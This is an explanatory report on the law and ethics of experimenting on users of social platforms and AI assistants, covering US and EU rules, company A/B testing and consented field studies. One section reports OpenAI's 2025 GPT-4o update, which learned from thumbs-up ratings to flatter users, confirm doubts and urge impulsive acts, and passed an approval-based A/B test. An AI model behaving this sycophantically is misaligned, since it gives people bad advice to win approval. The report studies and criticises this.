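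Techdirt objected in *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* that this reading would lead to absurd results, such as requiring a board's approval for an ordinary taste test. This is a poor example because the federal rule exempts most taste tests of wholesome food, and the Maryland Attorney General concluded in a letter on the 2002 bill that the federal exemptions still apply under state law.

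The Maryland law also does not cover every A/B test. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Relevant State Law Requirements* shows that the state uses the federal definition of research, so a company that tests two designs purely for its own use can argue that it is not seeking generalizable knowledge. This gives companies an unfortunate incentive not to publish, since a plan to publish makes a test look more like research.

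It is also unclear how the law applies to an experiment run from another state. The Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal Note* (2002) says the protections cover research "using a human subject in the State". If only the subject has to be in Maryland, the law covered the emotion experiment, because a random sample of 689,003 Facebook users almost certainly included some Marylanders. If the research itself has to take place there, Facebook has a better defense.

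Enforcement is the weakest part of the argument. Under the 2005 text of the Maryland Code, the attorney general may ask a court to prevent unlawful research, but not if a federal agency has decided that an investigation is unwarranted. Such an order is of little use against an experiment that ended two years earlier. The law matters more to a company still planning a test, especially one that intends to publish.

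### Whether a board could have approved the experiment

Michelle Meyer (2015), a legal scholar, described her 2014 Wired article on Facebook's experiment as mostly a regulatory explainer. In it she argued that a review board could lawfully have approved the study with altered consent. Facebook was always adjusting users' feeds, so a board could have found that the experiment exposed them to no more risk than their ordinary use of the site.

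The argument that the experiment posed minimal risk is reasonable but not conclusive. Facebook already left out about four fifths of the posts available to a typical user, and the average effect was tiny. But a review board would have had to decide before anyone knew the results, and some users had a 90 percent chance of losing each positive post whenever they loaded the feed. A board could have asked for a lower maximum chance of omission or for the exclusion of minors.

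Meyer's comparison is also partly circular. If daily life includes whatever a platform already does to its users, a company that manipulates people more can justify riskier experiments. A board could avoid this by comparing the experiment with ordinary experiences in general, such as reading a gloomy newspaper. The emotion experiment might well have passed that test too.

The practicability condition for a full waiver is harder to meet. Users who knew that the study was about emotional posts might have written differently, so complete disclosure would have spoiled the result. But Facebook could have invited people to a study of how the feed affects what they post, without mentioning emotions. It had more than 800 million users, and the analysis needed only about 620,000, so even a very low acceptance rate might have been enough. The people who accepted would not have been typical, which is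 a scientific drawback but doesn't make the study impracticable.

Facebook also did not debrief the experiment's participants. The rule requires debriefing only "whenever appropriate", but Facebook could have notified them at almost no cost.

Meyer is therefore probably right that a board could have approved a version of the experiment, though not quite the one that was run. The board in San Diego had already accepted a minimal-risk argument for the voting experiment. This doesn't answer Grimmelmann's complaint that no independent board considered these questions. A review might have changed only a few details, such as requiring debriefing and a lower maximum, but those changes would have mattered to the people affected.

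### What changed in 2018 and afterwards

The 2018 revision made consented research easier by adding the exemption for benign behavioral interventions and generally requiring a single board to review a study carried out at several US institutions. It also tightened the consent rules by requiring forms to begin with the information most likely to help a person decide whether to take part, and by adding the waiver condition on identifiable information.

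The revision did not extend the rule to companies that pay for their own research. HHS's *NPRM 2015* (2015), a summary of the proposals, included a modest extension to all clinical trials at US institutions that receive federal money for human research, whoever funded the trial. The final rule dropped this extension, which would have covered some university tests of whether a chatbot relieves depression, but not a company's own experiments or a study of voting.

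The main structure has not changed since. The Code of Federal Regulations still contained the rule in July 2026, and Maryland's law remains in force. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), an overview updated in April, describes the 2018 version of the rule as current. It raises AI as an issue for Congress, but focuses on researchers who use people's existing data to develop AI, and on AI that can re-identify people in supposedly anonymous data. It does not discuss experiments on the users of AI products.

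The Common Rule treats information as identifiable only if the researcher can readily find out whose it is. If a company removed the names from its users' conversations before giving the conversations to a university, the university's review board might decide that the university's part of the work involved no human subjects. But a long conversation can reveal a person's job, town and family troubles, so the person may still be identifiable without the name.

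The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for clinical studies of medical products. Those rules could apply to a study of an AI companion that its developer presents as a treatment for depression, even if the study has no federal funding.

### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to both companies and universities, regardless of who funds the research. It also applies to an American company that offers its assistant to people in the EU. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including records that a company stores under a user number instead of a name.

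Researchers need a legal basis for using such data. Consent is one, but a company can also rely on its "legitimate interests" if the users' interests and rights do not outweigh them. A company might justify an ordinary A/B test this way. It must still tell users what it does with their data and why, and before starting a risky project it must assess the likely effects on them.

The GDPR is stricter about data on political opinions and health. A company that wants to record how named users voted will normally need their explicit consent. Scientific researchers can proceed without consent only where EU or national law allows it and provides suitable safeguards, so the requirements can differ between countries.

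Under the GDPR, consent means permission to use a person's data, not agreement to take part in an experiment. A company might randomly vary its assistant's answers without asking users, then seek their explicit consent only when it surveys them about their votes. This could satisfy part of the GDPR while leaving users unaware of the experiment until it was over. The earlier conversations would still be a problem, because what users say about a referendum may itself reveal their political opinions.

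### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds rules about the system itself. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

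These conditions exclude most ordinary persuasion. An assistant that gives accurate arguments for a ballot measure may change votes without impairing anyone's judgment. A test in which it invents facts to see whether voters believe them is much closer to the ban, although a regulator would still have to show significant harm. A test that makes an AI companion cold towards lonely users might meet the harm condition more easily, but coldness is not obviously a manipulative technique.

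Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires developers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. Users of a well-known assistant already know, so the duty hardly affects a test of its answers. But it is a serious obstacle to experiments with covert AI participants, which depend on people not knowing. Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell users that they are in an experiment.

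The Act also has a list of "high-risk" uses, which includes AI systems "intended to be used for influencing the outcome of an election or referendum" or people's voting behavior. Whether a system is on the list depends on its developer's stated purpose, so the list covers a chatbot that a campaign builds to win votes but normally not a general-purpose assistant that happens to sway some voters. A company that instructs a special version of its assistant to argue for one side would find it hard to deny that this version is intended to influence votes.

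Articles 60 and 61 let developers test listed high-risk systems on the public before release, under conditions that include the following:

- The developer submits a plan to the national authority and obtains its approval. In many cases, 30 days without a reply counts as approval.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of the same length.
- Participants give informed consent after learning the test's nature, aims and duration. They can leave at any time and have their data deleted.
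- In practice, people can both reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Outside law enforcement, these articles have no equivalent of the Common Rule's waiver of consent. The last condition is also hard to meet in a test of political persuasion, because a voter can disregard a chatbot's recommendation but cannot take back a vote. The safest reading is that researchers should debrief participants before they vote, but then the researchers could not measure the chatbot's undisturbed effect on the result.

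The Act has two narrow exclusions for research. One covers AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A chatbot that a university builds for a single study could qualify, but a commercial assistant does not become exempt because a scientist uses it. The other covers research and testing before a system reaches the market, but it expressly leaves out testing in real-world conditions.

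In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of the high-risk rules. The main dates are now:

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Rules on real-world testing | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |

The postponement makes it somewhat unclear whether the testing articles apply before December 2027. They are in a different chapter from the postponed rules and appear to have kept their original date, but they apply to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A developer planning a political test before then would be wise to seek consent anyway.

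### The ballot-measure test under both systems

Suppose the test compares the assistant's usual answer about a ballot measure with a link to the official voter guide, and users are not told. In the EU, the equivalent would be a test during a national referendum. The rules differ according to who is responsible:

| Sponsor | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Company alone | No duty under the Common Rule; Maryland law may apply if the test is research | GDPR and AI Act apply; explicit consent normally needed to record votes |
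| Company with a university | Depends on the university staff's tasks, the funding and the university's own policy | Same duties, plus any ethics review that national law or the university requires |
| Federally funded team | Common Rule applies; a board must approve the test and any waiver of consent | US funding does not remove any EU duty; a research exclusion is possible if the team built the system solely for research |

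A company acting alone in the United States has the most freedom. If it runs a test only to decide how its assistant should answer, it can argue that the test is not research, even under Maryland law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could still object. Grimmelmann and Henry argued in 2014 that secret psychological experiments on consumers can be both unfair and deceptive. The argument would be stronger against a company that had promised neutral answers and then gave some users slanted ones.

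In a European referendum, the same company could probably compare its usual answer with the official guide without using Article 60, because neither version is intended to influence votes. It would still have to comply with the GDPR, particularly when it asked people how they had voted. If it added a version instructed to argue for a yes vote, it would be testing the kind of system on the high-risk list, and the case for informed consent under Article 61 would be much stronger.

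In the United States, when a university joins a test, small changes in the division of work can determine whether anyone reviews it. If a professor designs the two answers and receives only the final totals, a board could follow Cornell's example and decline to review the test. If the professor's assistants interview users about their votes, or receive conversations with names attached, the university is engaged in the research. It must then follow the Common Rule if the study has federal support, and its own policy may require review even if the study doesn't. A team that wants to publish should ask for review in any case, since a journal may require it.

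One realistic option for a federally funded team is to recruit adults, tell them that it will not reveal the study's exact purpose until later, and have them chat briefly with the assistant. This could qualify for the benign-intervention exemption, which covers information from participants' own answers but not voting records. Another exemption covers research on publicly available records, and one study can combine the two. The team could therefore also check whether participants voted, if the state's voting records count as public.

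The team could instead ask a board to waive consent for a test on ordinary users. The comparison with the voter guide has a fair chance of meeting the minimal-risk condition, because users could come across either version in daily life. A comparison that included a deliberately one-sided answer would be harder to defend, because secretly steering a person's vote arguably affects their rights.

The team would also have to explain why it could not ask for consent. Researchers can already study how much a conversation changes opinions with participants' consent, so wanting to study that again would be a poor reason. The team would have a better argument if it wanted to know how an answer affects people who brought up the measure themselves, because inviting people to a study of political advice could change who asks and how carefully they read the answer.

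A board might also overlook the effect on the election, as San Diego's seems to have done in 2010. The Common Rule requires boards to weigh risks to subjects, but a changed result affects everyone in the state, including people who have never used the assistant. The rule also bars boards from considering the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. That exclusion doesn't cover votes that change during the experiment, so a board is free to ask about them, but the approval criteria don't clearly require it to.

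## Company A/B testing: who reviews it and what people object to

US law lets most companies set their own rules for tests on their users, and companies run many such tests. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, a handbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu, experimentation leaders at Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft, draws on experience at companies that each run more than 20,000 tests a year. Michelle Meyer (2018), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, cited figures suggesting that a Bing user is in about 15 experiments on any given day, and a Facebook user in about ten at a time.

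### From an idea to a launch

In 2012 a Microsoft employee suggested giving ads on Bing longer headlines. *Introduction and Motivation*, the handbook's opening chapter, describes how the idea waited in a queue for more than six months until a developer tried it on randomly chosen users. Within hours an alarm went off because the new version was earning too much money, which usually means a bug, such as recording the same revenue twice. But the 12 percent increase in revenue was real, and it was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

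A well-run test goes through roughly these steps:

1. The team writes down a hypothesis that the data could disprove, the measures it expects to change, and the smallest effect it wants to detect. All of these are on the design checklist in *Three key checklists and remedies for trustworthy analysis of online controlled experiments* (2019).
2. It chooses one main measure for the decision, known in the industry as the overall evaluation criterion.
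3. It sets guardrails, which are other measures that must not get noticeably worse, such as loading time or the number of crashes.
4. It starts with a small share of users to catch serious faults, then expands the test. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, recommend running it for at least a week, to cover both weekdays and weekends.
5. Alarms watch the measures during the test. Microsoft's experimentation team recommends alerts on both the main measure and the guardrails, and its advice also covers shutting down the worst tests automatically.
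6. The team compares the groups and decides whether to give everyone the new version.

The main measure is the hardest part of an A/B test to get right, because it has to respond within a week or two and still predict long-term success. If a search engine gets worse, for example, people have to search more often to find an answer. A test that counted searches would favor the worse version, at least until people switched to a competitor. Kohavi and Longbotham prefer to count how often people come back.

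Guardrails limit the damage when a change improves the main measure but harms users. When Bing tested extra links in its advertisements, revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and users became less engaged. Showing fewer advertisements removed the harm to users and still left a gain of tens of millions of dollars a year.

Teams also check that the groups are the size they planned. Suppose a test assigns 100,000 users by coin toss and records 50,800 in one group and 49,200 in the other. Each group would typically differ from 50,000 by only about 158 users by chance, so a gap this large almost certainly means something is broken. For instance, if one version crashes, the test may fail to record the users who had the worst experience with it.

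Companies test so much because their staff are bad at predicting what will work. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the measure they were supposed to improve, and for some measures at Bing and Google the success rate is 10 to 20 percent. Senior staff don't seem to predict much better. A senior vice-president at Amazon forbade an engineer, Greg Linden, to work on recommending products based on a customer's shopping cart, saying it would distract people from paying. Linden tested the feature anyway, and it won by a wide margin.

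### Who reviews a test

A/B tests normally run without users' consent, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. Ethical review is far from automatic too. The handbook's chapter *Ethics in Controlled Experiments* offers questions to help staff decide when to seek expert advice, which implies that many tests will go ahead without it.

Since about 2007, Google has had an experiment council, a group of engineers who check proposals against a list of best practices. Staff then discuss the results in a forum open to the whole company. The council mainly checks whether the experiment is well designed. Meyer considers this an ethical matter too, since a badly designed experiment burdens people without answering its question.

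Facebook set up a more elaborate process after the outcry of 2014. Jackman (2016), in *Research review at Facebook*, explains that employees must first propose any research to a research lead, who is an expert in the field and trained in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve ordinary product tests, such as changing the color of a button. Studies of particular groups or deeply personal topics go to five people with experience in research, ethics, law and policy. The research starts only if all five agree that the benefits are clear and that Facebook has dealt with the possible harms.

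Under this system, the emotion experiment would probably have gone to the five reviewers, but it is much less clear that they would have stopped it. All five were Facebook employees, and the Benton Institute noted that the company declined to name them. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* quoted Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, as saying that such a board needs a member "who can't get fired".

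Outsiders also can't tell how strict the reviewers are. When Facebook announced the changes in October 2014, a commentary published by the Petrie-Flom Center (2014), a health law center at Harvard, welcomed the plan to keep publishing research but called the promise of better review impossible to assess. Jackman later described the procedure in some detail, but didn't say how many proposals the group had rejected or changed.

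Microsoft and the fitness-tracker company Fitbit have sent some of their research to external review boards, and the genetic testing company 23andMe began doing so for most of its research in about 2009. But Meyer points out that a board working for a company can almost always do no more than advise management, which makes the final decision.

She recommends including both ethicists and ordinary users. A lay member might have warned Facebook, for example, that many users didn't know the news feed was selective. But one or two lay members may not feel able to speak up among experts, so a company might learn more from the kind of survey Schechter and Bravo-Lillo recommend.

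### OkCupid's false scores and LinkedIn's job contacts

In July 2014, a month after the emotion experiment became a scandal, the dating site OkCupid announced that it had been experimenting on its users too. OkCupid calculates a match score for each pair of users from their answers to questions. To test whether the score predicted compatibility or only worked by suggestion, it told some pairs who scored 30 percent that they had scored 90 percent. People who saw the inflated score were more likely to write to each other and to keep talking. OkCupid told them their true scores afterwards.

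OkCupid had a good reason to ask whether its match scores worked only by suggestion. If they did, the site was misleading everyone who relied on them, and a test was the best way to find out. But people had come to the site for honest advice about whom to meet, and some may have wasted an evening or been hurt because of a false score.

OkCupid could also have learned most of what it wanted without lying. It could have hidden the scores from a random group of users and checked whether high-scoring pairs still got on better than low-scoring ones. Comparing this group with users who saw their true scores would have shown how much the scores influenced people. This design would not have measured the effect of an inflated score, but OkCupid needed to know that only if it was considering inflating scores.

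Over five years, LinkedIn randomly varied its "People You May Know" contact suggestions for more than 20 million users. Some users got more suggestions of people they shared few contacts with. The experiments involved no false statements. Researchers from LinkedIn and several universities reported in the journal Science in 2022 that moderately weak connections helped people change jobs the most. This supported, with some refinement, an old theory that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work.

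People objected to these experiments because the version of the feature a user got may have affected whether that person found a job, and users did not know that their suggestions were part of an experiment. But LinkedIn had to suggest contacts by some rule, and before the experiments nobody knew which rule was best for job seekers.

### The A/B illusion

If LinkedIn had picked one rule by instinct for everyone, it might have given all its users the worse suggestions, and probably nobody would have complained. Meyer uses the term "A/B illusion" for people's tendency to object more to comparing two untested policies than to imposing one of them on everyone. She and the psychologist Christopher Chabris argued in an article, summarized by the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), that experimenting without consent is sometimes more ethical than following intuition.

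Meyer gives the example of a chief executive who wants employees to save more for retirement and suspects that a letter telling them how much colleagues of the same age are saving would help. The executive could send everyone this letter or keep sending everyone the usual one, and nobody would expect her to ask for consent. If she sends each letter to a randomly chosen half of the employees, she finds out which works better, and nobody gets a letter that she couldn't have sent anyway. Meyer argues that if both letters are acceptable and the executive doesn't know which is better, the test should be acceptable too.

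The education company Pearson drew criticism for randomly giving schools one of three versions of its mathematics and computing software, two with encouraging messages and one without. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) point out in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* that students who got no encouragement attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might well have added the messages for everyone and made its product worse.

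A reasonable reply to Meyer is that people have some reason to want notice of an experiment even if they accept both versions. When a company treats everyone alike, users can compare experiences, notice a problem and complain together. In a secret experiment, a person who gets the worse version may not know that another exists. This reply is weaker for online services, which often change for everyone without announcement.

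### Do people really object to experiments?

Meyer and colleagues tested the idea in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard safety precautions. One group read that he would print the precautions on the doctors' badges, another that he would put them on posters, and a third that he would randomly assign patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants rated the badges 3.93 on average, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

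The researchers found the same pattern in six of seven areas outside ordinary medical care, with an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. The exception was a basic income policy. In the four studies where they analyzed written comments, 18 percent of people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told those affected, compared with under 1 percent of people who read about a single policy. None of the descriptions had mentioned consent.

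Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disagreed with Meyer and colleagues that people are averse to experiments. In their own research on companies, they had found that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it. When participants found every policy acceptable, they also found the experiment acceptable, even if it involved deception or a lack of consent. They also corrected a problem in Meyer and colleagues' statistical analysis, and the aversion disappeared in all seven of the original nine scenarios that they tested.

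Comparing average objection rates can mislead. Suppose 20 percent of people object to policy A and a different 20 percent object to policy B. An experiment exposes people to both policies, so 40 percent may object to it. The experiment would then look twice as unpopular as either policy, even though nobody objects to experiments as such.

Meyer and colleagues published percentages that allow a rough check. The fourth column is the sum of the percentages who objected to each of the two policies, which would equal the share who objected to at least one if nobody objected to both.

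| Subject | Object to A | Object to B | A + B | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Recruiting health workers | 9.4% | 9.9% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Reducing poverty | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Teachers' well-being | 12.1% | 27.8% | 39.9% | 31.7% |
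| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

Objections to the experiment exceed the sum of objections to the two policies in only one row, by just 0.3 points. Dislike of the policies could therefore, in principle, explain all seven results. It probably doesn't explain them completely, because some people surely object to both policies, which would make the share who object to at least one lower than the sum. We can't tell how much lower from these figures, because each participant rated only one option.

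Two other results are harder to explain by dislike of the policies. In one study, participants rated a doctor's decision to give all his patients "drug A", give them all "drug B", or assign the two at random. They had no reason to prefer either drug, but still rated the experiment much lower, by 0.96 standard deviations. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, asked each participant to rate both policies and the experiment. In five studies with 1,955 participants, people often disapproved of the experiment while approving of both policies.

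Some people therefore do object to experiments as such. The evidence is strongest in medicine, where patients expect a doctor to know what is best for them. None of the seven scenarios in the table was about a social network or a chatbot. When companies run experiments, the content of the worst version may matter more to people than the randomization. That would fit the 2014 survey on the emotion experiment, in which respondents were most comfortable with the version that only added cheerful posts.

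### Where the argument stops

Meyer's argument works only if the company could reasonably give either version to everyone. Kohavi and Longbotham turn this into a practical test by asking whether the company could make the change for all users without an experiment. LinkedIn's versions pass because each was a plausible way to suggest contacts, but OkCupid's false scores fail because a dating site that gave them to everyone would be cheating its customers.

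The emotion experiment is less clear. Facebook could have decided to show everyone somewhat fewer gloomy posts as a product change, but it is hard to imagine the company hiding most cheerful posts from everyone, so the most extreme treatments were useful only for research.

Asking whether a company would make the same change for everyone is sometimes too strict a test if taken literally. Amazon once slowed its pages by a tenth of a second to measure the effect, and sales fell by 1 percent. No shop would choose to be slower for everyone, but the customers lost almost nothing, and Amazon learned how much speed was worth.

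The test can also be too lenient, because it depends on what the company is willing to do. Meyer describes an experiment in which the casino company Caesars put out two groups of slot machines that were identical except that one group kept 5 percent of the money players put in and the other kept 7 percent. Players didn't seem to notice the difference, so Caesars switched all its machines to 7 percent. The experiment passes the test easily because Caesars did apply the worse terms to everyone, but players lost more money because of what the company learned.

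Kohavi and Longbotham also suggest asking whether an experiment would cause a public relations problem if a newspaper reported it. Asking this might have stopped OkCupid, but it measures embarrassment rather than harm, since a headline may make a harmless test sound sinister or a harmful one sound dull.

In the ballot-measure example, the company could compare two accurate answers, either of which it would be happy to give everyone. Meyer's argument supports this test as long as the company doesn't know that one is worse. It doesn't support giving some users a deliberately one-sided answer to find out how much the assistant can sway them. The company would not want to give everyone that answer, and if it did, that would be a more serious problem than the experiment.

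### The flattering chatbot that passed its A/B test

An experiment also has to measure the right thing, or it may favor the worse version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version got through the company's checks.

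Developers train such a model partly by scoring its answers and adjusting it to produce more of the kind that scores well. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

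OpenAI then ran automated tests on the new version. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests that counted towards the launch decision measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, though their concerns were mostly about tone and style. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the positive test results more weight than the expert testers' impressions and launched the new version.

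The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

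An A/B test that measures user approval can favor an assistant that harms users. Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about their business plans, and 40 of the plans are bad. Users give a thumbs-up to 80 percent of answers that praise their plan and 60 percent of answers that criticize it. An honest assistant praises the 60 good plans and criticizes the 40 bad ones, and gets 48 + 24 = 72 thumbs-up. A flatterer praises all 100 plans and gets 80. The flatterer would win the A/B test by 8 percentage points, although it gave 40 people bad advice.

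More users would not fix this, because the error is in the measure. A larger test would only make the company more certain of the wrong answer. The A/B test was also a poor check on the training because OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in both, so a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well in the test.

The episode partly supports Meyer. The A/B test exposed a small number of people to the flattering model, while the launch exposed hundreds of millions, so launching without a test would have been no safer. But the test did not help either, and its reassuring results may have made OpenAI more likely to launch. The testers' vague unease was a better guide than the data, unlike at Amazon, where the company was right to trust the data over a vice-president's opinion.

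OpenAI announced these changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the A/B results look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to its checks before launch.
- It would give more weight to the judgment of people who try the model.
- It would sometimes invite volunteers to try a new version early and comment on it.
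- It would improve its A/B tests and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

The first change is probably the most important, because good A/B results can no longer outweigh a serious concern about behavior. Volunteers in the early trial also give a form of consent, though they may be less vulnerable to flattery than people who turn to ChatGPT in a crisis.

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help when users eventually discover that they got bad advice, but less so when they never find out or come to depend on the flattery. Counting return visits has the same weakness. It works for a search engine, which people go back to because it finds things, but they may go back to a flattering chatbot because they are lonely.

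### What companies could disclose

In *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)*, Polonioli and colleagues (2023) argue that a company should always ask whether an A/B test raises ethical concerns, without claiming that every test does. They propose a set of principles to protect users, customers and society. They also suspect that many "dark patterns", designs that trick or pressure people into choices, became common because they did well in A/B tests. OpenAI likewise released the flattering version of GPT-4o after it did well in A/B tests, although the company had not intended to manipulate anyone.

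A company's principles do little for users if outsiders can't check whether it follows them. In its account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI was unusually frank about which checks failed and why it ignored a warning. But it didn't say how many users were in the A/B test, how long the test ran or how large the apparent improvement was, so outsiders can't judge whether a better test would have caught the problem. The checks it described were also about whether the model was ready to launch, and none was a separate ethical review of the experiment on users.

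A company could publish a short record of each test that might affect people's beliefs, feelings or important decisions. The record would list the versions, the main measure, the guardrails, the number of users and the length of the test, along with who approved the test and what the company decided. Publishing it after the test ended would keep it from influencing the participants. The record would add little to the cost of the test, though companies would probably resist revealing product plans to competitors.

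Deciding which tests need such a record is difficult. Suppose the company in the ballot-measure example tests a friendlier tone and judges it mainly by thumbs-up ratings. Nobody intends to study voting, and under a system like Facebook's, a research lead might approve the test as an ordinary product improvement. But a friendlier assistant may also agree more readily with whatever users already think about the ballot measure. That could make some of them more likely to vote, while the company would see only that users were happier.

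The company could check for this before involving any users. Staff could ask both versions the same questions about the measure, posing sometimes as a supporter and sometimes as an opponent, and compare the answers. If the friendlier version changes its account of the facts to suit the person asking, the company should fix that before the A/B test begins.

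## Choosing a form of consent that keeps the setting realistic

A company that asks for consent has to choose whom to ask, when, and how much to tell them. In several large field experiments, people agreed to take part without knowing what the researchers would change, which kept much of the realism of a secret test. The main drawback is that fewer people take part, and those who do are less typical.

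The table lists the options from most to least consent.

| Form of consent | What people know beforehand | What it protects | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prior consent | The purpose and the treatments | An informed choice about everything | Lowest, since people may react to the purpose |
| Consent with details withheld | That they are in a study, and its risks | The choice to take part | Better, since people don't know what to look for |
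| Standing consent | That experiments will happen over some period | The same choice, made once | Better still if people stop thinking about the study |
| Notice with opt-out | That a test may happen, if they read the notice | People who notice and object | High |
| Community approval | Often nothing, but their representatives know | The group's shared interests | High |
| Waiver with debriefing | Nothing until afterwards | The right to know, and sometimes to withdraw data | High |
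| No consent | Nothing | Nothing beyond the researchers' own restraint | High |

### Treatments that participants can see

Full consent takes away little realism when participants will notice the treatment anyway. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024) reports an experiment with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, in which a random subset deactivated their accounts for six weeks before the US election. It would have been impossible to hide this treatment from them. Deactivation reduced their political participation, mainly online.

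It can be harder to get people to comply with a treatment they can see. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 and recommended that some of them follow five creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December 2024. Some got only the recommendation, which changed their viewing modestly. Others could earn $20 for each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos, and they watched 11 to 15 videos per creator.

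Among people given quizzes, following progressive creators moved policy views to the left by about 0.1 standard deviations, compared with following creators who avoided politics. But the quizzes also increased people's total social media use by about 10 percent, and those who followed the non-political creators became more conservative. Chmel and colleagues think this happened because the extra time online exposed them to more right-leaning content. If so, the quiz payments changed people's politics for reasons unrelated to the creators.

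The researchers suggest that their estimates may be too low, because people probably feel closer to creators they have chosen themselves. The estimates could also be too high, since people who expect a quiz watch more carefully than people who are scrolling casually.

A four-week trial of ChatGPT that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published in 2025 had a similar limitation. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, so the participants were not quite ordinary users. The researchers randomly varied whether people typed or spoke, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or about anything they liked. People who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, but the amount of use was not randomized, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial did follow people through a month of daily life, which a short survey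 conversation can't do.

### Agreeing to a study without knowing the change

For the 2020 election, Meta worked with outside academics on a series of experiments with consenting users. One of them, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether political echo chambers make people more extreme. Facebook invited users through a message at the top of their feeds. For three months, it then showed half of the volunteers less content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Participants didn't know which half they were in.

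The treatment cut the share of like-minded content from 53.7 to 36.2 percent, as intended. None of the eight main measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

Participants could leave at any time and could withdraw their data until the researchers removed identifying information in February 2023. The researchers would have ended the treatment before the election if it had affected people's welfare much more than expected. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* adds that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings. These safeguards don't seem to have made the setting less realistic, because participants kept using their own accounts in the ordinary app.

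Researchers can also do this without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited X users who agreed to install a browser extension for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, later published in Science. An AI model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds.

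Among the 1,256 people who finished, those who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just significant. Afterwards, 74.2 percent of participants told the researchers they had not noticed any effect of the extension, and others guessed at changes that had not happened. People who don't know what a study changed can hardly adjust their answers to please the researchers.

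The study was still somewhat artificial. Participants had to use X every day and only in a web browser, and the extension delayed the feed by about three seconds when it first loaded. Outsiders also have little access to the pool of posts a platform could have shown, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to such experiments. To add hostile posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to take them from other participants' feeds.

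In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' usual ranking with five alternatives, including one that promoted compassionate posts and demoted insults. Together the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, though this result was not significant at the 5 percent level.

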